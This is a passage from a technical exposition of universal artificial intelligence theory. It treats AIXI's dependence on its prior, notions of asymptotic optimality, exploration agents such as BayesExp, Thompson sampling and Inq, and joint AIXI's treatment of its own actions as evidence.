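The agent can fail in this way even when it can recover from every mistake. Suppose that $\beta$ always brings reward 1 in one environment and reward 0 in the other, while $\alpha$ always brings 1/2. With geometric discounting, trying $\beta$ once is worthwhile only if the agent gives the first environment a weight of at least $(1-\gamma)/(2-\gamma)$. This threshold is 1/11 for $\gamma = 0.9$ and about 0.01 for $\gamma = 0.99$. A more patient agent will therefore try $\beta$ at a lower weight, but for any fixed $\gamma$ below 1 the threshold is positive, and an agent whose weight is below it never tries $\beta$.

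### The dogmatic prior

AIXI's weights come from its universal machine. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, show that some machines make AIXI follow an arbitrary computable policy $\pi$, such as "do nothing". They define an environment $\nu$ that behaves exactly like the mixture $\xi$ as long as the agent follows $\pi$. After the first departure from $\pi$, it gives reward 0 forever. A program can simulate $\pi$ and check the agent's actions against it, so $\nu$ is lower semicomputable. The new mixture is

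$$\xi' = \tfrac12\,\nu + \tfrac{\varepsilon}{2}\,\xi.$$

It gives positive weight to every environment that $\xi$ contains, so it is also universal. Leike and Hutter call the corresponding weights a dogmatic prior.

While the agent follows $\pi$, the two parts of $\xi'$ make identical predictions, and no percept can shift weight between them. The posterior weight of $\nu$ stays at $1/(1+\varepsilon)$ and that of $\xi$ at $\varepsilon/(1+\varepsilon)$. Following $\pi$ has the same value in both parts, namely $V^\pi_\xi(h)$. Any other action has value 0 in $\nu$ and at most 1 in $\xi$, which gives

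$$Q^*_{\xi'}(h,a) \;\le\; \frac{\varepsilon}{1+\varepsilon} \;<\; \varepsilon \qquad \text{for } a \ne \pi(h).$$

Whenever $V^\pi_\xi(h) > \varepsilon$, the action of $\pi$ is the only optimal one. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$, the agent gives $\nu$ a weight of about 0.91 and values any departure from $\pi$ at no more than 0.091. If it expects a value of 0.11 from following $\pi$, it keeps following $\pi$, even if another action would in fact bring reward 1 forever.

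AIXI can keep following $\pi$ indefinitely. Suppose the true environment is deterministic and the value of $\pi$ in it stays above some positive number. By on-policy value convergence, $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ approaches that true value. It is not 0 at any step, because $\xi$ includes environments that reproduce the history so far and then give reward 1 forever. $V^\pi_\xi(h)$ therefore has a positive lower bound, and if $\varepsilon$ is below that bound, AIXI never deviates from $\pi$.

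Leike and Hutter apply this to an agent that receives reward 1 for each bit it predicts correctly. If $\pi$ gets every third bit right, AIXI with the matching dogmatic prior does too, which is worse than flipping a coin. They note that an agent that considers only the next reward succeeds at this task. When such an agent is confident that the next guess of $\pi$ is wrong, it expects almost no reward from following $\pi$, so it loses almost nothing by departing. The first reward it gets by departing refutes $\nu$. An agent with a longer horizon also counts the later rewards it expects from $\pi$, so it keeps following $\pi$.

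Leike and Hutter regard the universal machines they construct for such priors as unnatural, but they know of no satisfactory criterion for naturalness. The dogmatic machine is hard to exclude by its distance from an ordinary one, since by their estimate a program for the original machine needs at most $\lceil \log_2(1/\varepsilon) \rceil$ extra bits to run on the dogmatic one, which is 4 bits for $\varepsilon = 0.1$. Requiring short translations to and from a reference machine still leaves the reference machine to be chosen.

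### What remains of AIXI's optimality

A policy is Pareto optimal if no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Hutter proved in 2002 that AIXI is Pareto optimal, but Leike and Hutter prove that every policy is, including "do nothing". If another policy does better than $\pi$ in some environment, there is a history at which the two first choose different actions. Some computable environment reproduces that history and then gives reward 1 forever if the agent takes the action of $\pi$, and reward 0 forever otherwise. The other policy does worse than $\pi$ there. The argument works even if $\pi$ is uncomputable, because the environment's program only has to contain one action of $\pi$.

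In 2007, Shane Legg and Hutter proposed measuring a policy's intelligence by its initial value under $\xi$. AIXI also has the highest score on this measure, by definition, if both use the same mixture. If the mixtures differ, AIXI's score can be arbitrarily close to the lowest possible one. Any computable policy scores within $\varepsilon$ of the maximum under some mixture.

A computable policy can also come close to the maximum under AIXI's own mixture. With $\gamma = 0.9$, a policy that follows a table of AIXI's actions for the first 44 steps comes within 0.01 of the maximum, because later steps carry less than 1% of the weight. This is compatible with the earlier result that no computable policy stays within $\varepsilon$ of the optimum at every history.

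None of this contradicts Bayes-optimality, because AIXI still maximises expected reward under its prior. An agent that is 91% sure of punishment is right to avoid it. Leike and Hutter conclude that AIXI is a relative theory of intelligence that depends on the choice of machine.

There is also a positive theorem that holds for every prior with positive weights. Take a class of environments and some policy $\pi'$ that generates the history. As Kim and Lee (2026), in *A Model-Free Universal AI*, define it, a policy $\bar\pi$ is self-optimizing if, for every environment $\nu$ in the class, $V^*_\nu(h) - V^{\bar\pi}_\nu(h)$ tends to 0 with probability 1 on the histories that $\pi'$ produces in $\nu$. Hutter proved in 2002 that if any policy is self-optimizing for the class and $\pi'$, then so is the Bayes-optimal policy $\pi_\xi$ for a mixture over that class. The main step is

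$$w(\mu \mid h)\bigl(V^*_\mu(h) - V^{\pi_\xi}_\mu(h)\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\bigl(V^*_\nu(h) - V^{\pi_\xi}_\nu(h)\bigr) \;\le\; \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid h)\bigl(V^*_\nu(h) - V^{\bar\pi}_\nu(h)\bigr).$$

The first inequality holds because no term of the sum is negative, and the second because $\pi_\xi$ maximises the weighted average of the values. The right-hand side tends to 0 because, for each environment, either its weight tends to 0 or $\bar\pi$ becomes optimal in it on the observed history. The weight of the true environment $\mu$ stays above some positive number, so the shortfall of $\pi_\xi$ in $\mu$ tends to 0.

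The theorem does not help in the class of all computable environments, because that class has no self-optimizing policy for some histories. The jackpot and trap environments show this when the history consists only of $\alpha$. Suppose a policy takes $\beta$ at a time when a fraction $d$ of the current discount weight is still to come. It falls short of the optimum by $(1-d)/2$ in the jackpot and by $d/2$ in the trap. The two shortfalls add up to 1/2, so they can't both tend to 0.

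Leike and Hutter mention an exception for ergodic Markov decision processes, in which the agent can keep returning to every state. If the agent's effective horizon also grows without bound, the Bayes-optimal policy becomes optimal in the limit. The horizon matters for the same reason as in the example with a single trial of $\beta$, where the threshold for experimenting falls to 0 as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

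### Optimality in the limit

Self-optimizing policies must cope with histories that another policy produced. One can ask for less and let the agent choose its own actions, including actions that it takes only to learn. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, define two such conditions. A policy $\pi$ is strongly asymptotically optimal in a class if, in every environment $\mu$ of the class,

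$$V^*_\mu(h_{<t}) - V^\pi_\mu(h_{<t}) \to 0$$

on the history that $\pi$ itself produces. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over the first $t$ steps tends to 0. A weakly optimal agent may make serious mistakes forever, as long as they take up a vanishing fraction of its steps. In stochastic environments, both conditions have to hold with probability 1.

Hutter conjectured that AIXI is weakly asymptotically optimal. Lattimore and Hutter report that Laurent Orseau disproved this in 2010 for every Bayesian agent with a fixed prior, by showing that AIXI eventually stops exploring. Meulemans and colleagues attribute AIXI's failure to its prior, but Orseau's result implies that no fixed prior avoids it entirely.

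Lattimore and Hutter's own negative theorem covers all deterministic computable environments and any computable discount whose remaining weight never reaches 0. By their definition, a policy is deterministic. The theorem has three parts:

1. No policy is strongly asymptotically optimal.
2. No computable policy is weakly asymptotically optimal.
3. With the weights $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, no policy is weakly asymptotically optimal, whether or not it is computable.

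To illustrate the first part, let $\gamma = 0.9$, and suppose "up" always brings reward 1/2 and "down" always brings 0. From some step $T$ onward, a strongly optimal policy must never take "down" three times in a row, because its value at the start of each such run is at most $0.9^3/2 \approx 0.36$, while the optimal value is 1/2. Now change the environment from step $T$ onward so that the third "down" in a row brings reward 1, and so does every "down" after it. The policy never makes such a run, so it never receives the new reward, and its value is at most 1/2. An agent that switches to "down" for good has value $0.9^2 = 0.81$.

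For general discounts, the proof uses runs that carry a quarter of the remaining weight and establishes a gap of at least 1/4. Kim and Lee interpret the theorem as ruling out deterministic policies for every tolerance below 1/4. But the proof as it stands supports only tolerances below 1/8, because a policy that keeps making these runs may lose little more than 1/8 in the original environment.

The argument relies on a fixed step $T$ after which the policy makes no more long runs. A randomised policy may have no such step. *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments* (Cohen, Catt and Hutter, 2019) gives the example of an agent that explores with probability $1/t$ at step $t$. The probability falls to 0, but its sum over all steps is infinite, so the agent never stops exploring. Leike and Hutter's table of optimality notions lists strong asymptotic optimality as impossible,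 which is correct only for deterministic policies.

The second part reuses the environment that rewards every departure from $\pi$, in which $\pi$ has value 0 and the optimum is 1.

Randomising does not help here. Suppose a program can compute a stochastic policy's action probabilities for every history. An environment can then estimate these probabilities to within 0.1 and give reward 1 only for the action with the lowest estimate. The policy takes that action with probability at most 0.6, so its value is at least 0.4 below the optimum at every step. Cohen and colleagues mention that a simple modification of this kind rules out strong optimality for computable stochastic policies. Because the gap never shrinks, this construction also rules out weak optimality, which Lattimore and Hutter had left as an open question.

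The third part concerns agents that look further ahead as they age. With $\gamma_t = 1/(t(t+1))$, the effective horizon grows in proportion to $t$, so an agent testing a long-term possibility at step $t$ has to explore until about step $2t$. By then the test has taken up half the agent's life, and repeating such tests forever would keep the average gap away from 0. If the agent stops testing, it can miss a reward in an environment where only such a test would find it.

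For geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter describe a policy that is weakly optimal in all deterministic computable environments with probability 1. It lists these environments and acts optimally for the first one that fits the history. At each step $t$, it has probability $1/t$ of starting a burst of about $\log t$ random actions. The bursts eventually become longer than any fixed horizon, so some burst will by chance follow a better plan for long enough to refute a wrong hypothesis. The policy is not computable, because no program can generate a list of exactly the computable environments.

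### Agents that explore for information

Random exploration is wasteful when an agent can calculate where it would learn something. The usual measure of learning is the information gain from a further piece of history $h'$,

$$\mathrm{IG}(h' \mid h) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid hh') \ln \frac{w(\nu \mid hh')}{w(\nu \mid h)},$$

which is 0 if the weights stay the same. In the example with the jackpot and the trap, $\alpha$ has an expected gain of 0. Taking $\beta$ reveals which environment is true, and with weights 0.4 and 0.6 its expected gain is about 0.67.

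BayesExp, which Tor Lattimore introduced in 2013, adds exploration of this kind to AIXI. As Leike and Hutter (2015) describe it in *On the Computability of Solomonoff Induction and Knowledge-Seeking*, the agent checks whether the best achievable information gain within the effective horizon exceeds a threshold $\varepsilon_t$, which falls slowly to 0. If it does, the agent pursues information for that whole horizon. Otherwise it takes one step of the reward-maximising policy for $\xi$. BayesExp is weakly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments if the effective horizon grows more slowly than $t$. Geometric discounting satisfies this condition, but power discounting does not.

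BayesExp needs exactly optimal policies for both reward and information, and Leike and Hutter expect that it is not limit computable. They therefore replace both policies with near-optimal ones whose tolerances shrink over time. This agent is limit computable and still weakly optimal, under a slightly stronger condition that links the threshold to the horizon. The comparison with $\varepsilon_t$ could again run into ties, but an estimate accurate to within a small fraction of $\varepsilon_t$ is good enough. By the argument against computable policies, no weakly optimal agent for this class is computable.

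Thompson sampling explores without calculating information gain. The agent draws one environment at random according to the posterior weights, acts optimally for it over an effective horizon, and then draws again. Under the dogmatic prior with $\varepsilon = 0.1$, about one draw in eleven comes from the $\xi$ part of the mixture, so the agent eventually tests alternatives to $\pi$. Leike proves that the expected gap between the agent's value and the optimal value tends to 0. Cohen and colleagues describe Thompson sampling as weakly but not strongly optimal. The algorithm needs the posterior weights, which are limit computable, and a good policy for the environment it draws. An $\varepsilon$-optimal policy is also limit computable for any lower semicomputable environment.

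Inq, the "inquisitive" agent of Cohen and colleagues, is strongly asymptotically optimal in all computable stochastic environments if the effective horizon is bounded. At each step it considers expeditions, which are plans for the next $m$ steps that maximise expected information gain. It takes the action prescribed by the $m$-step expedition that began $k$ steps ago with probability

$$\min\left\{\frac{1}{m^2(m+1)},\; \eta \cdot \text{expected information gain of that expedition}\right\},$$

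where $\eta$ is a constant. There are $m$ possible values of $k$ for each $m$, and the caps add up to 1 over all expeditions. With the remaining probability, Inq maximises reward under its current beliefs.

Inq decides at each step whether to continue an expedition, so a long expedition requires many separate random choices, and the agent is never committed to one that would ruin its value. Cohen and colleagues use a prior that falls slightly faster than $2^{-K(\nu)}$ so that its entropy is finite, which limits the total information the agent can gain. The probability of exploring therefore falls to 0. Since that probability depends on the expected information gain, the expected gain from even the most informative expedition must also approach 0. The agent's predictions are then accurate for every plan of a given length, including plans it does not follow, so the policy it estimates to be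 best is nearly optimal.

No computable policy can match this guarantee. Inq is uncomputable, but it becomes computable if the class of environments is finite. Cohen and colleagues tested an approximation on grids in which one cell gives a reward with probability 0.75. The approximation did about as well as BayesExp on both 10 × 10 and 20 × 20 grids. It did about as well as Thompson sampling on the smaller grid and better on the larger one. Cohen and colleagues do not know whether strong optimality is possible with an unbounded horizon, but they tentatively suspect that it is not.

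### Exploring into traps

In the example with the jackpot and the trap, the policy that takes $\beta$ at the first step is strongly asymptotically optimal in both environments. If $\beta$ leads to the jackpot, the agent gets the optimal value. If it leads into the trap, every policy has value 0 from then on, so the agent's value is still optimal. A policy that avoids $\beta$ forever is not even weakly asymptotically optimal, because it fails in the jackpot environment.

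This remains true if the jackpot has a weight of only 0.01. A strongly optimal agent must still take $\beta$ at some point, although it expects a value of only 0.01 from $\beta$ and could keep a value of 1/2 by not taking it. Thompson sampling samples the jackpot environment once in a hundred draws on average and then takes $\beta$. For Inq with $\eta = 1$, the expected information gain is about 0.056, so it takes $\beta$ with at least that probability at every step.

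Lattimore and Hutter acknowledge that their definitions count an agent as optimal if it enters a "hell" it cannot escape. Leike and Hutter add that BayesExp has to take exploratory actions that it knows are very likely to be extremely costly or dangerous. They therefore doubt that weak asymptotic optimality is a good criterion, and they leave open what a better one would be. Cohen and colleagues reply that no agent can guarantee a bounded loss across many environments with different traps, but that we can still ask an agent to make the best of whatever situation it ends up in.

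That reply is convincing only if the agent does not end up in too bad a situation. Leike makes this precise for recoverable environments, in which an agent can make up for its mistakes. In these environments, under assumptions on the discount, asymptotic optimality implies sublinear regret, meaning that the average reward lost per step, compared with following the best policy from the start, tends to 0. Where mistakes can be final, there is a stronger case for the AIXI that refuses $\beta$ at a weight of 0.01, even though it may miss the jackpot forever.

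For one known computable environment, by contrast, a program can find an $\varepsilon$-optimal policy without exploring. An agent that knows the environment that defeats a given computable policy $\pi$ can act optimally by computing the action of $\pi$ and taking a different one, so every such environment has a simple computable optimal policy. But no single computable policy becomes optimal in all of these environments, even on average and in the limit.

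## Solomonoff induction over the agent's own actions and percepts

The joint universal distribution $M$ predicts actions as well as percepts, whereas the mixture $\xi$ takes actions only as inputs. Suppose the true environment $\mu$ is a computable measure and has a computable optimal policy $\pi^*$. On the histories that $\pi^*$ produces in $\mu$, the predictions of $M$ become accurate for both actions and percepts, and the expected return under $M$ approaches the optimal value. This guarantee may not hold for an agent that uses $M$ to choose its own actions, because such an agent may not behave computably.

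### Histories from a computable optimal policy

A program for $\mu$ and a program for $\pi^*$ together make a program for the history distribution $\mu^{\pi^*}$, which multiplies their probabilities step by step. This distribution is therefore a computable measure, and $M$ dominates it:

$$M(h) \;\ge\; c\, 2^{-K(\mu)-K(\pi^*)}\, \mu^{\pi^*}(h) \qquad \text{for every history } h,$$

where $c > 0$ depends only on the universal machine. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, establish this dominance for every pair of a lower semicomputable policy and a lower semicomputable environment.

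With $\mu^{\pi^*}$-probability 1, it follows that

$$M(a_t \mid h_{<t}) - \pi^*(a_t \mid h_{<t}) \to 0 \quad\text{and}\quad M(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) - \mu(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t) \to 0.$$

This is Solomonoff's convergence theorem, which *Universal Prediction of Selected Bits* (Lattimore, Hutter and Gavane, 2011) states for sequences drawn from any computable distribution. If $\mu$ and $\pi^*$ are both deterministic, only one history is possible, and it is computable. *Solomonoff induction* (2026) treats this as the special case in which a computable measure puts all its probability on a single sequence.

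Neither Wyeth and Hutter nor Lattimore and colleagues draw a conclusion about optimal values, but one more step gives it. Let $V_M(h)$ be the expected normalised discounted reward after $h$ if $M$ predicts the future actions as well as the percepts, with reward 0 after a history ends. Dominance implies merging, so the total variation distance $D(h_{<t})$ between $M$ and $\mu^{\pi^*}$, given the history so far, tends to 0. As with $\xi$, this distance bounds the value error. Since $\pi^*$ is optimal, its value is $V^*_\mu$, and so

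$$\bigl|V_M(h_{<t}) - V^*_\mu(h_{<t})\bigr| \;\le\; D(h_{<t}) \;\to\; 0 \qquad \text{with } \mu^{\pi^*}\text{-probability } 1.$$

In the earlier example of a machine that is either good or worn, the optimal policy runs the machine when it is good and repairs it when it is worn. Given a long record of this policy, $M$ assigns probability close to 1 to a repair after every worn state. The expected return under $M$ is then close to $20/29 \approx 0.69$ when the machine is good and $18/29 \approx 0.62$ when it is worn. Getting these values doesn't require solving the planning problem, because the record already contains the solution.

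Predicting the actions as well as the percepts raises the error bound in proportion to the length of the policy's program. If the programs for $\mu$ and $\pi^*$ have 100 and 20 bits and we ignore the constant $c$, the expected squared errors over the whole history add up to at most $120 \ln 2 \approx 83.2$. For $\xi$, which only learns the environment, the bound is $100 \ln 2 \approx 69.3$. The increase can be even smaller if every history has a unique best action, because one fixed planning program then turns a description of $\mu$ and the discount into $\pi^*$, so the policy adds only a constant to the length of that description.

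### Actions that the policy never takes

In the machine's record, no one ever runs it when it is worn. The hypothesis $\mu^{\pi^*}$ gives this action probability 0, so if someone takes it, the hypothesis loses all its weight. $M$'s predictions then depend on other hypotheses, which may be wrong forever.

A simpler environment allows a proof. Action $\alpha$ brings reward 1/2 at every step until the agent first takes $\beta$. From that step on, every reward is 0, so the optimal policy always takes $\alpha$. Let $h_t$ be the history of $t-1$ steps in which the agent takes $\alpha$ and receives reward 1/2, and consider what $M$ predicts if the agent takes $\beta$ at step $t$.

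The histories $h_t\beta$ for different $t$ are mutually exclusive, so their probabilities under $M$ add up to at most 1, and a program can approximate these probabilities from below. By a standard result on Kolmogorov complexity, $M(h_t\beta)$ is therefore at most $C\,2^{-K(t)}$ for some constant $C$. For each $t$, a program that prints $h_t\beta$ and then reward 1 forever has to specify little more than $t$, so it contributes at least $c'\,2^{-K(t)}$ for some constant $c' > 0$. Dividing this lower bound by the upper bound shows that $M$ gives "reward 1 forever" a probability of at least $c'/C$ after $\beta$, at every step $t$. The estimated value of $\beta$ therefore never falls below $c'/C$, although its true value is 0.

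For some universal machines, the estimate for $\beta$ is close to 1. We can mix a small share of $M$ with a large share of a semimeasure that, for each $t$, assigns probability $2^{-K(t)}$ to $h_t\beta$ followed by reward 1 forever. The mixture still dominates everything that $M$ dominates. On the optimal history, its estimate for $\alpha$ approaches 1/2, while its estimate for $\beta$ can stay above 0.9. An agent that trusted both estimates would then choose $\beta$ and enter the trap.

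A computable policy that takes every action with at least a fixed probability removes this gap. Let $\pi$ be such a policy, and let $Q_M(h,a)$ be the expected return under $M$ after $h$ and action $a$. Conditioning on an action of probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ can magnify the distance between two distributions by at most the factor $1/\pi(a \mid h)$, so

$$\bigl|Q_M(h,a) - Q^\pi_\mu(h,a)\bigr| \;\le\; \frac{D(h)}{\pi(a \mid h)}.$$

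If the denominator never falls below a fixed positive number, the error tends to 0 for every action. *Unbounded Embedded Agency* (Wyeth, 2025) uses the same idea for a related agent whose chosen action sometimes changes at random, and describes giving every action a fixed chance as a way to avoid dividing by zero.

Deviating from $\pi^*$ can reduce the agent's expected reward. Suppose the agent in the trap environment follows $\pi^*$ except that it takes $\beta$ with probability 0.01 at each step. With $\gamma = 0.9$, its initial value $V$ satisfies $V = 0.99\,(0.05 + 0.9\,V)$, so $V \approx 0.454$ instead of 0.5. The agent eventually falls into the trap with probability 1, after 100 steps on average. If $\beta$ gave reward 0 for only the current step and did not trap the agent, the value would be 0.495.

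Letting the chance of exploring shrink to 0 would sacrifice less reward. But $D$ can fall more slowly than any computable function that tends to 0, so the bound may then give no useful guarantee. The estimates also converge to the values of the exploring policy, which can differ from the optimal values.

### When the agent itself uses $M$

In the results above, the optimal policy produces the history and $M$ only predicts it. Here, the agent chooses its actions by maximising expected reward under $M$. No program can compute $M$, and there is no known proof that a program can compute the agent's policy $\pi$. If no program can, $\mu^\pi$ may not be among the hypotheses, a problem Wyeth describes as AIXI being too smart to understand itself.

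However, $M$ can dominate $\mu^\pi$ even if $\pi$ is uncomputable. The history distribution $\mu^\pi$ depends only on what $\pi$ does at histories that can occur in $\mu$. If $\pi$ agrees with a computable policy at all of these, both policies produce the same history distribution, and $M$ dominates it. AIXI with a dogmatic prior can agree with a computable policy in this way, although its own policy is uncomputable. The agreement can also begin after some finite history, because a program can store that history.

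The expected return under $M$ then converges to the value of the agent's policy. That value is optimal only if the agent has settled on optimal behaviour.

If the agent has a fixed finite lifetime, every deterministic policy is computable because a finite table can store it. This makes the condition easy to satisfy, but the guarantee is nearly useless. If the environment is deterministic and the agent makes $m$ arbitrary binary choices, the table that records them may need about $m$ bits. The error bound is then $m \ln 2$, which allows large errors on most of the $m$ steps.

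### Joint AIXI and actions as evidence

Wyeth and Hutter define an agent, joint AIXI, that plans with $M$ in place of $\xi$. They first extract an environment from $M$ by keeping only its predictions of percepts:

$$M_{\mathrm{env}}(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} M(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k).$$

Joint AIXI is a policy that is optimal in $M_{\mathrm{env}}$. It plans in the same way as AIXI, but its predictions combine the hypotheses differently:

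$$M(e \mid ha) = \sum_\nu w(\nu \mid ha)\,\nu(e \mid ha), \qquad w(\nu \mid ha) = w_\nu\,\frac{\nu(ha)}{M(ha)}.$$

The weight of a hypothesis $\nu$ includes the factor $\nu(ha)$, which contains the probabilities that $\nu$ assigns to past actions and to the action $a$ the agent is considering. A hypothesis therefore gains weight if it makes $a$ likely, even though the agent has not yet taken $a$. (Wyeth and Hutter's formula for the weight omits the prior factor $w_\nu$, which their derivation requires.)

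Suppose there are two hypotheses about the universe, each with weight 1/2, and that only the next reward matters:

| Hypothesis | Chance that the agent takes $\alpha$ | Reward after $\alpha$ | Reward after $\beta$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lucky | 0.9 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Unlucky | 0.1 | 0 | 0.2 |

Under either hypothesis, $\beta$ brings 0.2 more than $\alpha$. An agent that treats its actions as inputs keeps the weight of each hypothesis at 1/2, so it expects 0.4 from $\alpha$ and 0.6 from $\beta$ and chooses $\beta$. Joint AIXI raises the weight of the lucky universe to 0.9 when it considers $\alpha$ and lowers it to 0.1 when it considers $\beta$. It therefore expects $0.9 \cdot 0.8 = 0.72$ from $\alpha$ and $0.1 \cdot 1 + 0.9 \cdot 0.2 = 0.28$ from $\beta$, and chooses $\alpha$.

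Causal decision theory evaluates an action by what it brings about, while evidential decision theory evaluates it by what one should expect on learning that the agent took it. Wyeth and Hutter classify joint AIXI as a sequential form of evidential decision theory that Everitt, Leike and Hutter described in 2015. They also call its planning somewhat short-sighted, because its prediction of the next percept accounts for the action it is about to take but not for the actions it intends to take later.

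The actions are evidence in this example because the hypotheses link the agent's behaviour to its luck. Wyeth and Hutter also consider a mixture over pairs of separate policies and environments, each with weight $2^{-K(\pi)}\,2^{-K(\nu)}$. The sum splits into one factor for actions and another for percepts. The action factor cancels from every prediction of a percept, and the remaining factor equals $\xi$ up to a constant. The distribution $M$ dominates this mixture but also contains hypotheses that do not split in this way.

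### The copy environment

Treating actions as evidence can interfere with learning even in a trivial environment. In Wyeth and Hutter's example, the agent chooses action 0 or 1, and the percept is a reward equal to the action. Since $\xi$ contains this copy environment with weight $w > 0$, it assigns the true percepts probability at least $w$ for every sequence of actions, however long.

For $M$, this is false. Lattimore and colleagues proved that there is an infinite sequence in which every second bit repeats the one before, but $M$'s probability for the repeated bits does not converge to 1. Reading the bits alternately as actions and percepts makes the sequence a history of the copy environment.

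The proof first constructs finite strings that are very unlikely to continue. For a given $n$, the construction starts with the empty string $z$ and approximates $M$ from below. Whenever the approximation shows that $z$ followed by some bit has probability above $2^{-n}$, the construction extends $z$ by the opposite bit. Each extension leaves behind a branch of probability above $2^{-n}$. These branches do not overlap, so there are fewer than $2^n$ extensions. Once the extensions stop, both continuations of $z$ have probability at most $2^{-n}$.

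The string $z$ itself is much more likely than that. A program that carries out the procedure needs to know only $n$. It prints $z$ bit by bit and then goes on searching forever without printing anything else. Hence $M(z)$ is at least a constant times $2^{-K(n)}$, and the probability that the string continues is

$$M(0 \mid z) + M(1 \mid z) \;\le\; \text{constant} \cdot 2^{\,1-n+K(n)}.$$

Since $K(n)$ is at most about $2\log_2 n$, this tends to 0. For $n = 20$, ignoring constants, it is about 0.0008.

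Lattimore and colleagues join such strings into an infinite sequence $\omega$, choosing each string to be extreme enough to outweigh the effect of everything before it. For any threshold above 0, the probability that $\omega$ continues falls below it at infinitely many points. No program can print $\omega$, because no program can tell in general when one of the strings is complete.

Now let the agent's actions be the bits of $\omega$. Suppose a program prints the beginning of $\omega$ and then stops printing. We can change it to print every bit twice except the last, which it prints once. The new program stops printing after an action and before the percept. At infinitely many steps, such programs hold at least a fixed share of the weight, so $M$ gives the correct percept a probability that is below 1 by at least a fixed amount.

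The lost probability goes to the possibility that the history ends, not to the wrong percept. Lattimore and colleagues add that the probability of the correct percept always stays above some positive constant, so someone who bets on the likelier percept will eventually always be right. But joint AIXI's value estimates can be inaccurate, because the agent counts the lost probability as reward 0.

Infinitely many factors below a number less than 1 drive a product to 0. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that along these actions

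$$M_{\mathrm{env}}(a_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \to 0, \qquad\text{while}\qquad \xi(a_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) \ge w > 0.$$

So $M_{\mathrm{env}}$ does not dominate $\xi$. They conjecture that $\xi$ does not dominate $M_{\mathrm{env}}$ either, because treating actions as evidence should sometimes improve prediction.

The failure may also depend on the version of $M$. Bauwens and Kuznetsov (2026), in *Solomonoff induction of selected bits and online classification*, allow $M$ to be any lower semicomputable semimeasure that dominates all the others, a broader definition than Lattimore and colleagues use. They think the failure occurs for some of these versions and not others, but they give no proof.

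### Rescaling the predictions

If the problem is probability lost to histories that end, an obvious remedy is Solomonoff's rescaling of the predictions:

$$\hat M(b \mid x) = \frac{M(xb)}{M(x0) + M(x1)}.$$

$\hat M$ learns to predict deterministic patterns within a sequence. Lattimore and colleagues consider a computable rule that looks at the sequence so far and either predicts the next bit or abstains. If the rule is right whenever it predicts, the probability that $\hat M$ gives to the correct bit at those positions tends to 1. The other bits can be anything, including bits chosen by an adversary with unlimited computing power.

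The proof compares $M(x)$, which includes contributions from programs that continue after printing $x$, with the smaller quantity $m(x)$, which includes only programs that print exactly $x$ and halt. Since the rule is computable, we can detect the first time a program's output breaks it and stop the program there. The stopped program prints a finite string and halts, so the programs that first break the rule immediately after $x$ together contribute at most a constant times $m(x)$. Lempp, Miller, Ng and Turetsky showed that $m(x)/M(x)$ tends to 0 along every infinite sequence. The conditional probability of the wrong bit given $x$ therefore also tends to 0.

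The result by Lempp and colleagues was a private communication, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov could not find a public proof. They prove convergence differently, without relying on that result, by analysing a game in which two players gradually raise the values of two semimeasures. If a program of length $k$ can check the pattern, the squared errors at the predicted positions sum to at most a constant times $k^4\,4^k$. Because this sum is finite, the errors converge to 0.

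The theorem applies to histories from any deterministic computable environment, because the rule can abstain when an action is due and compute the percept when a percept is due. Wyeth and Hutter conclude that $\hat M(e_t \mid h_{<t}a_t)$ tends to 1 whatever actions the agent takes. They extend this result to deterministic environments that are only lower semicomputable, provided that the history continues forever. In these environments, the rule may be undefined after actions the agent didn't take, so the argument needs a second theorem by Lattimore and colleagues, which requires the rule to be defined only along the actual history.

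A version of on-policy value convergence follows, though Wyeth and Hutter do not state it. Let the environment and the agent's policy $\pi$ both be deterministic, and let the effective horizon be at most $H$ steps for the tolerance $\varepsilon$. If the agent keeps following $\pi$, the rescaled distribution gives the next $H$ percepts that will actually occur the probability

$$\prod_{k=t}^{t+H-1} \hat M(e_k \mid h_{<k}a_k),$$

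which tends to 1 because each of its $H$ factors does. The estimated value of $\pi$ therefore differs from the true value by at most $\varepsilon$ in the limit. With $\gamma = 0.9$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, the horizon is 44 steps. Once every factor is at least 0.999, the value error is at most about 0.053. This holds even if $\pi$ is uncomputable, so it applies to a joint AIXI that uses $\hat M$ and breaks ties by a fixed rule. As with $\xi$, accurate estimates do not make the agent's actions optimal.

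The argument does not extend to horizons that grow without limit, because it would then need a bound on the sum of the errors, and Bauwens and Kuznetsov show that no such bound exists in general. For some computable patterns, the errors over the first $N$ positions can add up to at least a constant times $\log N/(\log\log N)^2$, even when the correct answer is always 0 and an adversary chooses the bits in between. With the mixture $\xi$, by contrast, the errors add up to at most $k \ln 2$ plus a constant if a program of length $k$ computes the answers, even without rescaling.

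The bound of $k^4\,4^k$ is also exponential in the length of the program. Bauwens and Kuznetsov obtain a much smaller bound, about $k^3 (\log k)^4$, for rules that compute a one-bit answer from the latest input alone within a fixed computable time limit. Their bound applies to the copy environment, with the action as input, but not to an environment in which the percept depends on the whole history.

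Environments with random percepts are harder. Lattimore and colleagues left open whether $\hat M$ learns a computable probability for some of the bits when the others are arbitrary, and Wyeth and Hutter think this is unlikely. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (Kusum, 2026) proves such a result for a different predictor, which has access to a reflective oracle.

### Whether joint AIXI takes the harmful actions

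The failure in the copy environment requires a particular kind of action sequence, which Wyeth and Hutter let an adversary choose. They do not know whether joint AIXI would ever produce such a sequence itself, so they also do not know whether it learns to behave well in reasonable environments.

There is a partial answer in the copy environment, where the optimal policy always takes action 1. If joint AIXI takes action 0 only finitely often, its history is a computable sequence, and $M$ learns to predict it even without rescaling. The harmful sequence is uncomputable, so it contains infinitely many 0s, and joint AIXI could produce it only by giving up an available reward infinitely often. Nobody has ruled this out, since the agent's estimates for the action it is not taking may be wrong.

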